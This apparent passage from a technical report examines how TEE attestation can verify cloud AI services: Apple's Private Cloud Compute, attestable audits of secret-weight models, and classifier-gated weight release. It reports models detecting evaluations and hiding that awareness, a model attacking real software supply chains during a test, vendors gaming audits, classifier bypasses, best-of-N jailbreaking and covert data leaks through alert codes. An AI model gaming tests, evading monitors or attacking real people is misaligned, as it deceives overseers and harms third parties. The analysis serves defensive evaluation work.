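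A third approach is to hash the documents given to the model for each request and sign those hashes with the answer. An investigator could then prove that the doctor's answer came from Monday's guideline, but by then the doctor might already have prescribed the drug. The hospital also has to keep every old version, because nobody can recover a document from its hash.

| Method | What it catches | What it fails to catch |
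|---|---|---|
| Hashed snapshot | Any change to the approved collection | Outdated or harmful documents already in it, and relevant ones that the search skips |
| Signed sources | Forged or altered documents | Old versions, harmful content from a genuine source, and relevant documents that the search skips |
| Per-request record | Later disputes about what the model read | Harm before anyone reads the record, and relevant documents that the search skips |

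Skipped documents are a problem for all three. If the search returns a genuine, current leaflet but skips a safety warning, the hashes and signatures are still correct. Duddu and He have the model read every record in a fixed order for every question. The TEE then signs the number of records read, and a verifier compares it with the size of the approved database. This rules out skipping, but the model could still overlook the warning as it reads.

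Scanning every record also hides the question's subject from the operator. Someone who saw which records the program fetched and guessed among them picked a relevant one 63% of the time with ordinary search and 5% of the time with the full scan.

The full scan is slow, however. The models took 1.9 to 3.2 seconds per record, so one question about 1,000 records would take 32 to 53 minutes. Several users' questcan share one scan, which reduces the computation per question, but Duddu and He think the method takes too much computation for databases of more than 100,000 records. It might suit a lawyer searching one case file overnight, but it is too slow for a doctor with a patient waiting.

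Signed guidelines and a record for each answer would be a sensible start for the hospital. The hospital could also sign a daily list of the current version of every guideline, and the measured code could refuse any other version. If the list expired after 24 hours, the operator could not keep using Monday's list. The doctor would then get Tuesday's dose, or an error message if the search program found only the old guideline.

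## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: one vendor approves, and publishes what it approved

In the hospital example, the hospital approves the documents and its supplier approves the code. Apple alone decides which releases may run in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its service for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple also makes the device and writes the server software, but it publishes the compiled programs it has approved and a log that lists them.

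PCC has been running since October 2024, and many people use it without knowing. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac proofread text locally but sent it to PCC for summarizing. The Mac did not notify the user when it used PCC and had no setting to keep all requests local.

### How a device decides where to send a request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 account of the design, describes these steps:

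1. The device puts together the prompt, the name of the model it wants and the settings for generating an answer.
2. Apple's load balancer, which spreads work over the machines, offers the device a small group of servers. It does not know who is asking, because an outside relay hides the device's network address.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and attestation. The server's measurements have to match a release in Apple's public transparency log.
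4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can read it.

As in WhatsApp's system, the log is the approved list. If a server runs software that Apple has not logged, the device will not send anything that server can decrypt.

A PCC server also enforces Apple's approval by running only code from a list that Apple has signed for that particular machine. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor in Apple's chips, loads the list, and nobody can add to the list while the server is running. The server has no remote shell, which rules out the kind of login that Bednar found on Venice's route. Its logs can contain only fields that Apple specified in advance.

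Apple gives a server its certificate only after inspecting the hardware at the factory and again in the data centre, where an outside observer monitors the process. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an audit commissioned by Apple, found these controls effective from May 2025 to April 2026 but gave no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services. The audit therefore gives some assurance that the servers are genuine, but not about which model answers a request.

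### What Apple publishes and what it keeps

In October 2024, Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* opened the company's research tools to everyone. Outsiders can get the following.

| Part of the service | What outsiders can get | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Release log | Measurements of the code in every production release | An entry can appear before the programs it refers to |
| Compiled programs | The operating system, applications and start-up firmware of every production release | Apple may wait up to 90 days after logging a release |
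| Source code | Selected components, including those that check attestations and filter the server's logs | Most of the code stays closed, and the licence restricts what people may do with the rest |
| Research environment | Tools that run a PCC release in a virtual machine on a Mac | The kernel and start-up process differ slightly from a real server's, and the models are for demonstration |
| Production models | Apple's technical reports and benchmark scores | The weights are secret |

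Anyone with a suitable Mac can use the research environment to start a release, send it requests and watch what it does. Apple also offers rewards for reporting security flaws, including up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs code with full privileges and up to $50,000 for showing that a configuration mistake exposes data.

A researcher can hash a published program and confirm that it matches the log, but nobody outside Apple can confirm that it was built from the published source code, because Apple's builds are not reproducible. Dittmar and colleagues add that the programs lack symbols, the names of functions and variables that help people follow compiled code. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that Intel publishes both the source code and reproducible builds for its TDX modules.

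When Apple announced PCC, the cryptographer Matthew Green found it unclear which machine-learning code and programs the company would release, according to Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024). Apple has since released the programs, but little of the source code and none of the production weights.

### Weights, adapters and settings that arrive later

Trail of Bits also described its own attack, which swaps a model's weights as the server loads them. PCC defends against this by protecting Apple's code and "model assets" with the mechanism that macOS uses to detect changes to its system files. The mechanism relies on a tree of hashes, as Tinfoil's disk images do.

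This should prevent an intruder from altering the weights in storage, but a device would still need a digest in the attestation or the log entry to verify which weights Apple chose to install. Apple originally promised to log measurements of "all code running on PCC", but weights are data rather than code. Apple has not promised users a digest of the model in any of its announcements.

Apple's current security guide also has a chapter on settings that Apple can change while a server is running and assets that the cloud distributes to it, according to the chapter list on ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' documents. Both can affect the server's behaviour until its next restart. Some assets could presumably influence answers, as a new adapter or a newly retrieved document does.

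A reviewer should compare the guide's appendix on the programs that read changeable settings with its appendix on the contents of an attestation. If a setting appears only in the first, Apple could change it without any device detecting the change.

Dittmar and colleagues found that each request contains the names of a model, an adapter and a tokenizer, along with codes for the language and the feature in use. In their tests, they requested a model called `instruct_server_v1.base`. As on OpenRouter, the same name could refer to different weights.

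The device also keeps a record, the Apple Intelligence Report, that shows users which software release the cloud was running. Users can identify the model from this record only if the release fixes the weights and every adapter.

### Moving into Google's data centres

In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud. Apple had built its newest models with the technology behind Google's Gemini models, and it needed more powerful machines for tasks such as complex reasoning. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel CPUs with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode and Google's Titan security chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) identifies the GPUs as NVIDIA's Blackwell model line.

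Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware that belongs to PCC, because it does not own those machines. The ledger could help against attacks such as TEE.fail, because a computer that used a stolen signing key to pose as a genuine TEE would not be listed. This defence works only if somebody, or the user's device, checks the attestation evidence against the ledger.

Apple also requires two roots of trust for the most sensitive components, meaning those that an attacker could use to smuggle out user data. A root of trust is the chip or key at which a chain of evidence ends, and a verifier has to accept it without further proof. The attestation of a sensitive component must rest on at least two roots from independent vendors. Suppose each vendor's key has a 1% chance of leaking in a given year. If the leaks are independent:

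chance that both leak = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000

The leaks might not be independent, though, because Google makes the Titan chip and also runs the data centre. If a component relied on Intel and Titan, and Google were the attacker, only Intel's root would be independent. A reviewer would need to know which pair of vendors each component relies on, but Apple's announcement does not name them.

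Ordinary confidential VMs are designed to run on a host computer that may be hostile, and their measurements leave out the host's software. Apple also measures the host's firmware and operating system, because privileged software on the host could be used to spy on the VM through side channels. Apple and Google built open-source software for the host so that outsiders can inspect it, as Patil and Lagar-Cavilla explain. The keys that decrypt requests are kept in a separate confidential VM that receives no outside input.

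None of this makes Google an approver. Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, wherever it runs.

### Which protections are in force?

In a talk later that month, Apple's security chief, Ivan Krstić, ranked cloud AI services on four levels, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026). Level 0 relies mostly on company policy. Level 1 adds measured start-up and tamper-resistant logs. Level 2 lets outsiders verify the software and stops operators from singling out a user. Level 3 also defends against advanced side-channel attacks and tampering with hardware before it reaches the data centre.

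The hardware ledger and the second root of trust belong to Level 3, and it is unclear how fully Apple has implemented them. NVIDIA wrote in June that PCC was already using its confidential GPUs, but Apple wrote that the Google Cloud version would be "gradually ramping" towards the full set of protections during a summer preview. Apple does not appear to have announced since then that the full set is in place.

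Apple also promised to update its security guide later in the year. The guide's chapter list recorded by ConductAtlas covers many newer features, but no chapter title mentions Google Cloud. The ledger and the double roots may not yet cover every request on Google's machines, so it is safest to treat them as commitments until Apple confirms that they do.

A user may also want to know which company's machine handled a request. A developer asked Apple about this in a forum post, *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*. The device already receives evidence about the server before it sends anything, so Apple could reasonably show the server's location and hardware vendors in the Apple Intelligence Report.

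### Testing the live service

In a 2026 paper at the security conference WiSec, Dittmar and colleagues checked whether the running service behaved as Apple's documents and source code suggest. They switched off some of a Mac's built-in protections to watch the programs that contact PCC, then confirmed that a research iPhone used the same software. Both devices followed the published protocol, apart from some differences in how they used tokens.

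PCC is free, so Apple uses tokens to limit how much each device can use it. A device obtains a long-lived token showing that it is eligible. It exchanges this for a batch of one-time tokens and attaches one to each request. Apple signs the tokens "blind", without seeing their contents, so it cannot link them to a person. A gateway checks the one-time token. The server that runs the model then checks the long-lived token, which the device encrypts along with the prompt.

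The researchers altered the tokens on their own devices and sent ordinary requests.

| Change | Result | What Apple's documents or code suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens from a different Mac, including mismatched pairs | Accepted | The service should check that the one-time token came from the long-lived one |
| One-time token used again | Accepted two to five times, then refused | Each token should work once |
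| Expired one-time token | Refused | Refusal |
| Long-lived token replaced entirely with zeros | Refused | Refusal |
| Signature on the long-lived token replaced with zeros | Accepted | The published source code checks the signature |

The server checked the long-lived token's challenge and public key identifier. It ignored the token's type, nonce and signature, even when the researchers blanked all three together.

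The immediate danger is small because an attacker still needs a valid one-time token, and the altered tokens did not expose anyone's prompts. Apple includes the long-lived token so that it can act against abuse in future, and an attacker could bypass such measures if the signature check were still off.

The researchers reported their findings to Apple before submitting the paper. Apple acknowledged the reports, thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

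### When the code contains a check that does not run

The signature test is the most useful result for anyone who approves software. Dittmar and colleagues conclude that the signature check in Apple's published source code does not seem to be active, although a reader of that code would assume that it protects the service.

This could have happened without Apple running unlogged software. The servers may have used a different version of the code, Apple may have compiled the program without the check, or a setting may have switched the check off. An unmeasured setting would not appear in the attestation.

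To get from published source code to a server's behaviour, a reviewer has to establish three things:

source code → compiled program → settings → behaviour

A reproducible build lets people check that a program was compiled from particular source code, and a measurement lets them check its settings. Experiments on the live service test its behaviour, but only in the cases somebody thinks to try. Apple's log identifies the compiled program, so it supports only part of the chain from source code to behaviour.

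Apple's published source code still helped the researchers. They noticed that each one-time token came with an extra random number, and that anyone who held this number and both tokens could tell that the tokens belonged together. This could reveal which requests came from the same device. Apple's published code included the same feature and explained its purpose. Apple limits the risk by giving the number and both tokens only to the server that handles the request.

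### Was it the same model?

Dittmar and colleagues also put thousands of multiple-choice questions to PCC between December 2025 and early March 2026. Apple and Google had announced a new model in January, so the researchers needed to know whether Apple had replaced the old one during the tests. They repeated selected requests, got the same results, and concluded that the model had not changed.

This inference is reasonable, although a small change to the weights might not have affected the answers to those requests. A digest of the weights in each attestation would have shown whether they had changed.

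A digest would also have helped explain a discrepancy in test scores. When the researchers gave the model five worked examples before each question, as Apple had done in 2024, it scored noticeably below Apple's published results. They suspect that configuration differences explain most of the gap, but they could not rule out that PCC was serving a different model from the one Apple had tested.

Such tests should be easier now. The researchers had to build their own way of sending questions because Apple didn't give other developers access. AIUU (2026), in *Private Cloud Computeとは*, explains that developers can now use PCC through Apple's Foundation Models framework. Access is free for those who meet conditions such as having fewer than two million downloads. A university could send the same questions every week and publish any change in the answers.

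### Is one accountable approver enough?

Leaving approval to Apple avoids the deadlock that can occur when a model owner, a data owner and an operator each have a veto. If a server has a dangerous flaw, Apple can approve a repair the same day. Apple also cannot easily blame a supplier for a bad release, because no release runs on PCC without Apple's approval. Very few iPhone owners could review a server image, so asking each of them for consent would add little protection.

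The public log makes this power harder to abuse. As on Azure, the company could not prepare an altered server for one person without leaving public evidence. It also could not direct that person's requests to the altered server, because the load balancer cannot identify who sent a request.

The log does not stop Apple from approving a bad release. If Apple logged a program that kept copies of prompts, every phone would accept it. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, a write-up of a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, states that "a published binary is not automatically a trusted binary." Mortensen founded Confident Security, which sells a similar service to other companies, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison. The point is still sound, and Apple keeps most of its source code closed, which makes it harder to check whether a published binary can be trusted.

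Outside review does find real problems. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that a researcher used Apple's research environment to find a serious flaw in PCC, for which Apple paid $150,000. A review like this can take place long after a release has gone live, though. In a bad case, the delay might look like this:

Apple publishes the programs: day 90

a researcher finds the fault: two weeks later, day 104

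Apple withdraws the release: one day later, day 105

Phones would send prompts to the faulty release for 105 days, and nobody could undo the exposure afterwards. Apple's rule is to publish within 90 days or once the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner, so the wait will often be shorter. Early publication would still not help if nobody examined the release. The log is designed to prevent entries from being deleted, so withdrawing a release requires giving devices a separate reason to refuse it, such as an expiry date.

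Mortensen's write-up includes a short program that applies a stricter rule. The client accepts software only if its hash is both in the public log and on a list of hashes the client's owner considers reviewed. This could prevent harm instead of revealing it later, but somebody has to maintain the second list. Apple could let a user choose an outside organisation to maintain it. If that organisation fell behind, the user's requests would have to wait or stay on the device.

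Apple also controls the program on the phone that checks the server, so it could in principle release a version that skips the check. It also makes the security chip in its own servers. In the Google Cloud version, the hardware evidence comes from several companies, but Apple still controls the phone software and approves the server software. If a second reviewer examined only the server software, users would therefore still have to trust Apple.

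A single approver with a public log seems a sensible starting point for phone features that hundreds of millions of people use. Apple could improve this system by publishing each routine release two weeks before phones accept it, which would not give anyone a permanent veto. It could also add digests of the weights and adapters to the log without revealing the weights themselves. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, because attackers can compare the old and new programs to find the flaw. An outside laboratory could examine these releases in confidence before they go live, and Apple could publish the programs once most of its servers had the fix.

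## Attestable Audits: approving weights that users may not inspect

If Apple added digests of its weights to the log, an iPhone could detect a change of model, but the digests wouldn't show how either model behaves. Outsiders can test openly published weights for themselves, but if the weights are secret, the digest doesn't show whether the model is safe or has a hidden backdoor.

A user would learn more from a test result for the model with that digest. If the vendor runs the test, the user has to trust the vendor about the score and which model was tested. An outside auditor would be more convincing, but the vendor won't hand over its weights. The auditor may not want to hand over its questions either, because the vendor could train the model on them.

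### A test that neither side can look into

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose that both sides send their secrets in encrypted form to a TEE running public code. The protocol has three stages, each in a new TEE:

1. Prepare the model. The provider checks the TEE's attestation and sends its encrypted weights. The TEE quantizes them, hashes both versions, and signs a statement that one came from the other. This stage is optional, and helps when the full model is too big for the audit machine.
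2. Run the audit. The auditor and a regulator have already agreed on the test code and questions. The provider sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code in the test or the model cannot interfere with the measurements. It publishes one overall result in a transparency log, with a signed statement that ties the result to the hashes of the weights and the test.
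3. Answer users. The serving TEE downloads the earlier statements and includes them in its own attestation. It hashes the model it receives and shuts down if the hash is wrong. The user checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. The answer comes back with a signed statement linking the model, the audit result, the prompt and the answer.

A user who gets a harmful answer can take that last statement to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

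Attestable Audits describes a signature that covers the model hash, the test hash and the result, but stage 2 of its pseudocode signs only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. If a system were built from the pseudocode, somebody could attach a better score to a genuine signature.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype without a GPU on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated virtual machines. They ran Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights rounded to 4 bits, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, XSum involves writing short summaries, and ToxicChat contains user messages, including attempts to provoke toxic replies.

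| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU. For the enclave, the same prices give:

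5.80 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 48 times

Schnabl and colleagues report speeds but no total run times. Their summaries had a median length of 38 tokens, so writing 500 of them would take roughly:

500 × 38 ÷ 1.84 ≈ 10,300 s, or nearly three hours

Reading the articles would take even longer. This is cheap at $0.38 an hour, but testing an agent on long tasks would be too slow to be practical. The design also gives each user session a fresh enclave, and copying the model into one took up to two minutes, which is longer than most people would wait.

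TEEs with GPUs have since removed most of this overhead. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) ran all 57 subjects of MMLU on Llama 3.1 8B in 7.9 minutes, using Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100. Hashing and attestation accounted for about 2.5% of that time. Quantizing the same model with a signed record of the input and output took under 14 minutes.

Their system can also leave a large test set on the host's disk. As with Tinfoil's weights, the TEE hashes the data as it reads it. It multiplies the questions' hashes together, keeping the remainder after division by a large prime q:

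digest = h(question 1, 1) × h(question 2, 2) × … (mod q)

Multiplication gives the same answer in any order, so the TEE can read the questions in random order. Each hash includes the question's position, which lets the TEE detect a host that supplies the wrong question. This method raised the extra work to about 11% of the run.

### Certificates for what a model does

Imamura's October 2026 paper, which has almost the same title, generalises the idea as property-based attestation. The term dates from 2004, when Sadeghi and Stüble argued that people who check a program care about its properties, not which exact program it is. In some earlier schemes, a trusted organisation signed a statement that a program had some property, but the signature did not prove that the organisation had inspected anything. Imamura replaces the organisation with a public auditing program in a TEE, so the resulting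 certificate shows that the audit ran.

For a language model with secret weights, the user needs two documents:

audit certificate: digest of the weights, audit settings, score

server's attestation: measurement of the serving code, digest of the loaded weights

The serving code is open source, so the user can confirm that it hashes the weights correctly. If the digests match, the score applies to the model that is answering. Imamura's example is a score for resisting prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in text the model reads.

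A vendor can reuse one certificate for every server that runs the model. If the chip maker later revokes the firmware the audit ran on, the certificate fails and the vendor has to repeat the audit.

Imamura only sketches the language-model case. The prototype checks a Python script's syntax, runs the security scanner Bandit on it inside an Intel SGX enclave, and signs the findings together with the script's hash. It covers only issuing certificates, and Imamura gives no running times. The other two papers provide the evidence that such audits are practical for language models.

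Imamura also thinks a neutral party should host the audit, because a vendor with physical access to the machine could use an attack such as TEE.fail to forge a certificate. Cloud companies are the suggested hosts, but some of them also sell AI models, so a competitor might host a vendor's audit.

### Who chooses the test?

Schnabl and colleagues keep the test code and questions secret from everyone except the auditor and the regulator, whereas the audit settings in Imamura's design are public. Secrecy makes it harder to train a model to do well on the test, but the user sees only a score on a test identified by a hash, and has to trust the auditor to have chosen sensible questions. That is still better than trusting the vendor, provided the vendor did not pick the auditor. An auditor could make itself easier to trust by publishing the scoring code and some sample questions, then releasing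 the other questions once it stops using them.

A vendor can also run many audits and show only the good results, as Imamura acknowledges. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each audit by luck:

chance of at least one pass in 20 audits = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Imamura recommends that users demand particular audit settings instead of accepting whatever certificate the vendor presents. As with the grant evaluator, the settings should fix the random seed. It would also help if the TEE logged the digests of the model and the test before the test starts. The vendor could still alter the weights slightly and try again, but everyone would see the abandoned attempts.

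### How much a score can tell an approver

The prototype's benchmarks would make a poor safety standard. Only ToxicChat tests for harmful behaviour, since MMLU measures knowledge and XSum measures summarizing. The test code also skipped prompts too long for the context window, so the results don't show how the models handle long documents.

The samples are small too. In the enclave, the model gave 12 toxic replies to 500 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 4.1%, a range that includes all four toxicity rates in the table. Even a model with no failures in 500 prompts could have a true failure rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 bad answers per million similar requests.

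An approver should therefore set the number of questions together with the pass mark. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than 1% of the time, the approver can accept at most one failure in 500 questions. This model would be far from passing. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test prompts, and the approver has to justify that assumption separately.

### When the audited model differs from the one in use

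Schnabl and colleagues would let a provider audit a quantized model and then serve the full one, treating the audit as a valid approximation. Their evidence supports this fairly well on average. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, the 4-bit model answered 56.2% of MMLU questions correctly and the 8-bit model 57.5%, counting only usable answers. They gave 12 and 11 toxic replies, respectively, out of 500.

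However, averages can hide differences in rare behaviour, and the Qwen model in *HindsightBench* behaved differently at 16 bits. The statement from stage 1 proves where the quantized weights came from, but an approver still needs to know how the full model behaves. The test takes eight minutes on one GPU, so there is little excuse for not auditing the exact version that users will get. Auditing the quantized version instead makes more sense when the full model is too large for the audit hardware.

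The system prompt causes a similar problem. The prototype ran the ToxicChat test with an instruction to be a helpful assistant. A company could serve the audited weights with an instruction to push its own products, and every answer would still come with the old score. The signed statement has no separate entry for the system prompt, so a user would notice the change only if the prompt was part of the measured image.

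*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* avoids this by signing the system prompt with each output. An approver could require the audit to use the production prompt, so that users can compare the two hashes. The sampling settings should also match. The prototype ran its tests at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.3, so its results are weak evidence about a service that runs at a temperature of 1.

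### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for internal signs of this in six models. In all six, a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer (guessing scores 0.5). This shows that the models' internal activity differs between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affects their behavior.

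More capable models may be better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so an auditor reading its answers would usually see no sign of it.

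*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warns that safety scores become optimistic upper bounds if models treat tests differently from real use. Scores can also understate a model's safety. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly in a test because it believes its actions have no consequences.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software supply chain during a security test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when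 the model thinks it is in a simulation.

An approver should therefore trust a bad result almost fully and a good one less. Attestation cannot fix this, because it proves only that the test ran as described. A dishonest vendor could train a model to behave well whenever a prompt looks like an audit question. Keeping the questions secret would help only a little, because the model just has to recognise the style of the test.

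The test code in an attested audit runs beside the weights, so unlike a test through an API, it could read the model's internal activity, as the classifier did, and report how strongly that activity indicated that the model recognised each question as a test. The auditor could also replay real conversations inside the TEE, with the users' consent and the production system prompt. Neither method would catch every model that hides its behaviour, but both would make a passing score more believable.

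### What users of the major APIs can verify

Customers of the largest AI services have nothing like this yet. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock as of May 2026. None offered attested inference through its model API, although Google and Amazon both rent TEEs to customers.

| What a customer may want to know | What the vendors provide | Can the customer verify it? |
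|---|---|---|
| Which weights answered | A model name | No |
| Where the request ran | Region settings, which vary by vendor | No; they concern routing and data residency, not the physical chip |
| How many tokens the model used | Usage counts | Only roughly, for text the customer can see |
| Whether reasoning text changed between requests | Signatures from Anthropic and Google | The vendor's own server checks them |
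| How a model scored in an evaluation | Reports from tools at Amazon, Google and OpenAI | No; the vendors do not sign the results |

OpenAI had scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, 2026.

Ansari expects attested inference to be feasible within two to three years and attributes the delay to product decisions rather than missing technology. For certificates of individual answers, Ansari estimates five to ten years. That looks too pessimistic for small models, because Chantasantitam and colleagues already produce such certificates. Producing them added 29 seconds to a 50-question session with Llama 3.1 8B, mostly for hashing the model. It will be harder for the largest commercial models because they run across many GPUs.

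The survey left out Azure, whose confidential service still covers only Whisper. It also left out consumer systems such as Google's Private AI Compute, whose assurances *OpenPcc* (2026) describes as hard to verify.

OpenAI has shown more interest in the technology since May. Tetali's 2026 conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, explored how a cloud AI provider could use confidential computing and remote attestation. In August, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). In the same announcement, OpenAI promises eligible API customers that it does not keep their prompts or answers after processing a request, but customers cannot confirm this from the outside.

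A company with its own commercial models can go further, as Cohere does. Each answer from its encrypted service includes an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check. But Cohere does not list the weights among the items it measures, and the certificate does not include a test result. A customer who wants a score tied to the exact weights in use is better off with an openly published model on a service such as Tinfoil, but will still have to run the test or find someone who has.

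## OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and OPAQUE's weight manifest: safety controls as a condition of running a model

An audit tests a model before anyone uses it, so it cannot catch a user who later asks the model for help with breaking into a bank. On an ordinary hosted service, the developer can look for such requests in its logs. A developer that lets a customer run its weights, or promises not to read prompts, can't check logs this way but may still want to prevent misuse, or at least learn of it.

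*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen login details between sessions, during an operation against roughly 50 organisations. Stolen logins sometimes belong to the AI developer's own business customers, who then also want the misuse detected.

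With attestation, the model owner can refuse to release the key that decrypts the weights unless the TEE also runs a safety classifier, a program (often a smaller model) that scores requests and answers for signs of harm.

### A key release that requires a classifier

Such a release could work like this:

1. The model owner approves a measured configuration containing the digest of the model, the digest of the classifier, and the score at which the service must block a request.
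2. The key service releases the weight key only to a TEE with this configuration.
3. Measured code hashes both sets of weights as it loads them, and stops if either digest is wrong.
4. A gate, the only program that accepts requests from outside, sends each prompt to the classifier, which returns a score from 0 to 1.
5. If the score is below the threshold, the gate passes the prompt to the model. It then has the classifier score the answer before the user sees it.
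6. If the classifier crashes, runs out of time or returns nonsense, the gate refuses the request.

The threshold needs approval as much as the classifier does. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and the classifier performs as follows:

threshold 0.5: blocks 90 harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, or 9,999

threshold 0.9: blocks 60 harmful requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000

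A model owner worried about its reputation might choose a threshold of 0.5, while a customer who wants fewer interruptions might choose 0.9. If an operator could set the threshold to 1.1, the classifier's digest would still match, but the classifier would block nothing because no score is above 1.

### A classifier in the image may do nothing

A launch measurement can show that the image contains the classifier, but the approver has to read the code to find out whether every request goes through it. A genuine, approved classifier could fail to protect anything if requests can bypass it.

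| Fault in the approved code | Result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts connections on a second port | Anyone who knows the port can bypass the classifier | Let the model accept requests only from the gate |
| The classifier reads only the start of a long prompt | An attacker puts the harmful part at the end | Score the prompt in overlapping pieces, or refuse long ones |
| The gate records the score but ignores it | The service logs misuse and answers anyway | Test that a high score blocks the request |
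| A time-out counts as a pass | An attacker overloads the classifier | Refuse the request |
| The service sends each word as the model writes it | The user has the answer before the classifier does | Hold back the text until the classifier has scored it |

WhatsApp's service once started despite a failed file check, and Apple's servers seem to skip a signature check in the published code. An approver should therefore test the live service as well as read its code.

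Encryption can help enforce the route. If users encrypt their prompts to a key that only the gate holds, a prompt that reaches the model by another path is unreadable. For each answer, the gate can also sign a record of the classifier's digest, the threshold and the result. An approver could then send the live service a harmless test phrase that the classifier always blocks, and see whether the service refuses it. This test would not catch code that treats the phrase specially.

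Unlike safeguards trained into the model, a separate classifier keeps working after a customer's fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals, as long as the customer cannot also replace the classifier.

### Misuse spread over many requests

A classifier with access to everything may still miss an attack if it evaluates each request separately. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives the example of requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest preparation for a cyberattack.

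An attacker can also reword a blocked request until one version gets through, a method known as best-of-N jailbreaking. If each version has a 1% chance and the chances are independent:

chance of success in 300 attempts = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of success in 20 attempts = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The measured code could therefore suspend an account after 20 refusals in a day, and it would only need to store the count, not the prompts. But an attacker could get around the limit by using several accounts, and a count of refusals would not reveal an attack made up of innocent-looking steps. To detect such an attack, a monitor needs to keep some of the text, or something derived from it, and compare requests over time.

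This is awkward for a company that has promised zero data retention (ZDR), meaning it does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic have come up with similar workarounds, but neither has shown that its system meets the conditions described above.

### What OpenAI has promised

Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on August 19, 2026, looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI wants it to catch multi-step attacks and agents that continue after a user has told them to stop.

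For ZDR customers, the prompts and answers stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems read the content in both cases. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI may then act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the relevant content in an appeal.

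OpenAI makes one exception. US law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for people to review, even for ZDR customers.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) also reported. OpenAI does not appear to have published the paper by early December. The August announcement does not mention attestation, a public log of the monitoring software or a procedure for approving changes to it. Based on the public evidence, customers cannot verify which software reads their prompts, and OpenAI presumably decides when to change it.

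The conference talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, considered attestation for safety systems. But its published description does not name Private Safety Processing, and it lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the difficulties. Customers most need answers on those points. Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research thinks the design is feasible and verifying it is the hard part, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026).

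### How much a category and a severity can reveal

A category and a severity sound harmless, and from an honest classifier they mostly are. A dishonest one could use them as a code. OpenAI has not published its list of categories, but suppose there were 16, with four levels of severity:

possible alerts: 16 × 4 = 64, enough to carry 6 bits each

alerts needed to leak a 256-bit encryption key: 256 ÷ 6 ≈ 43

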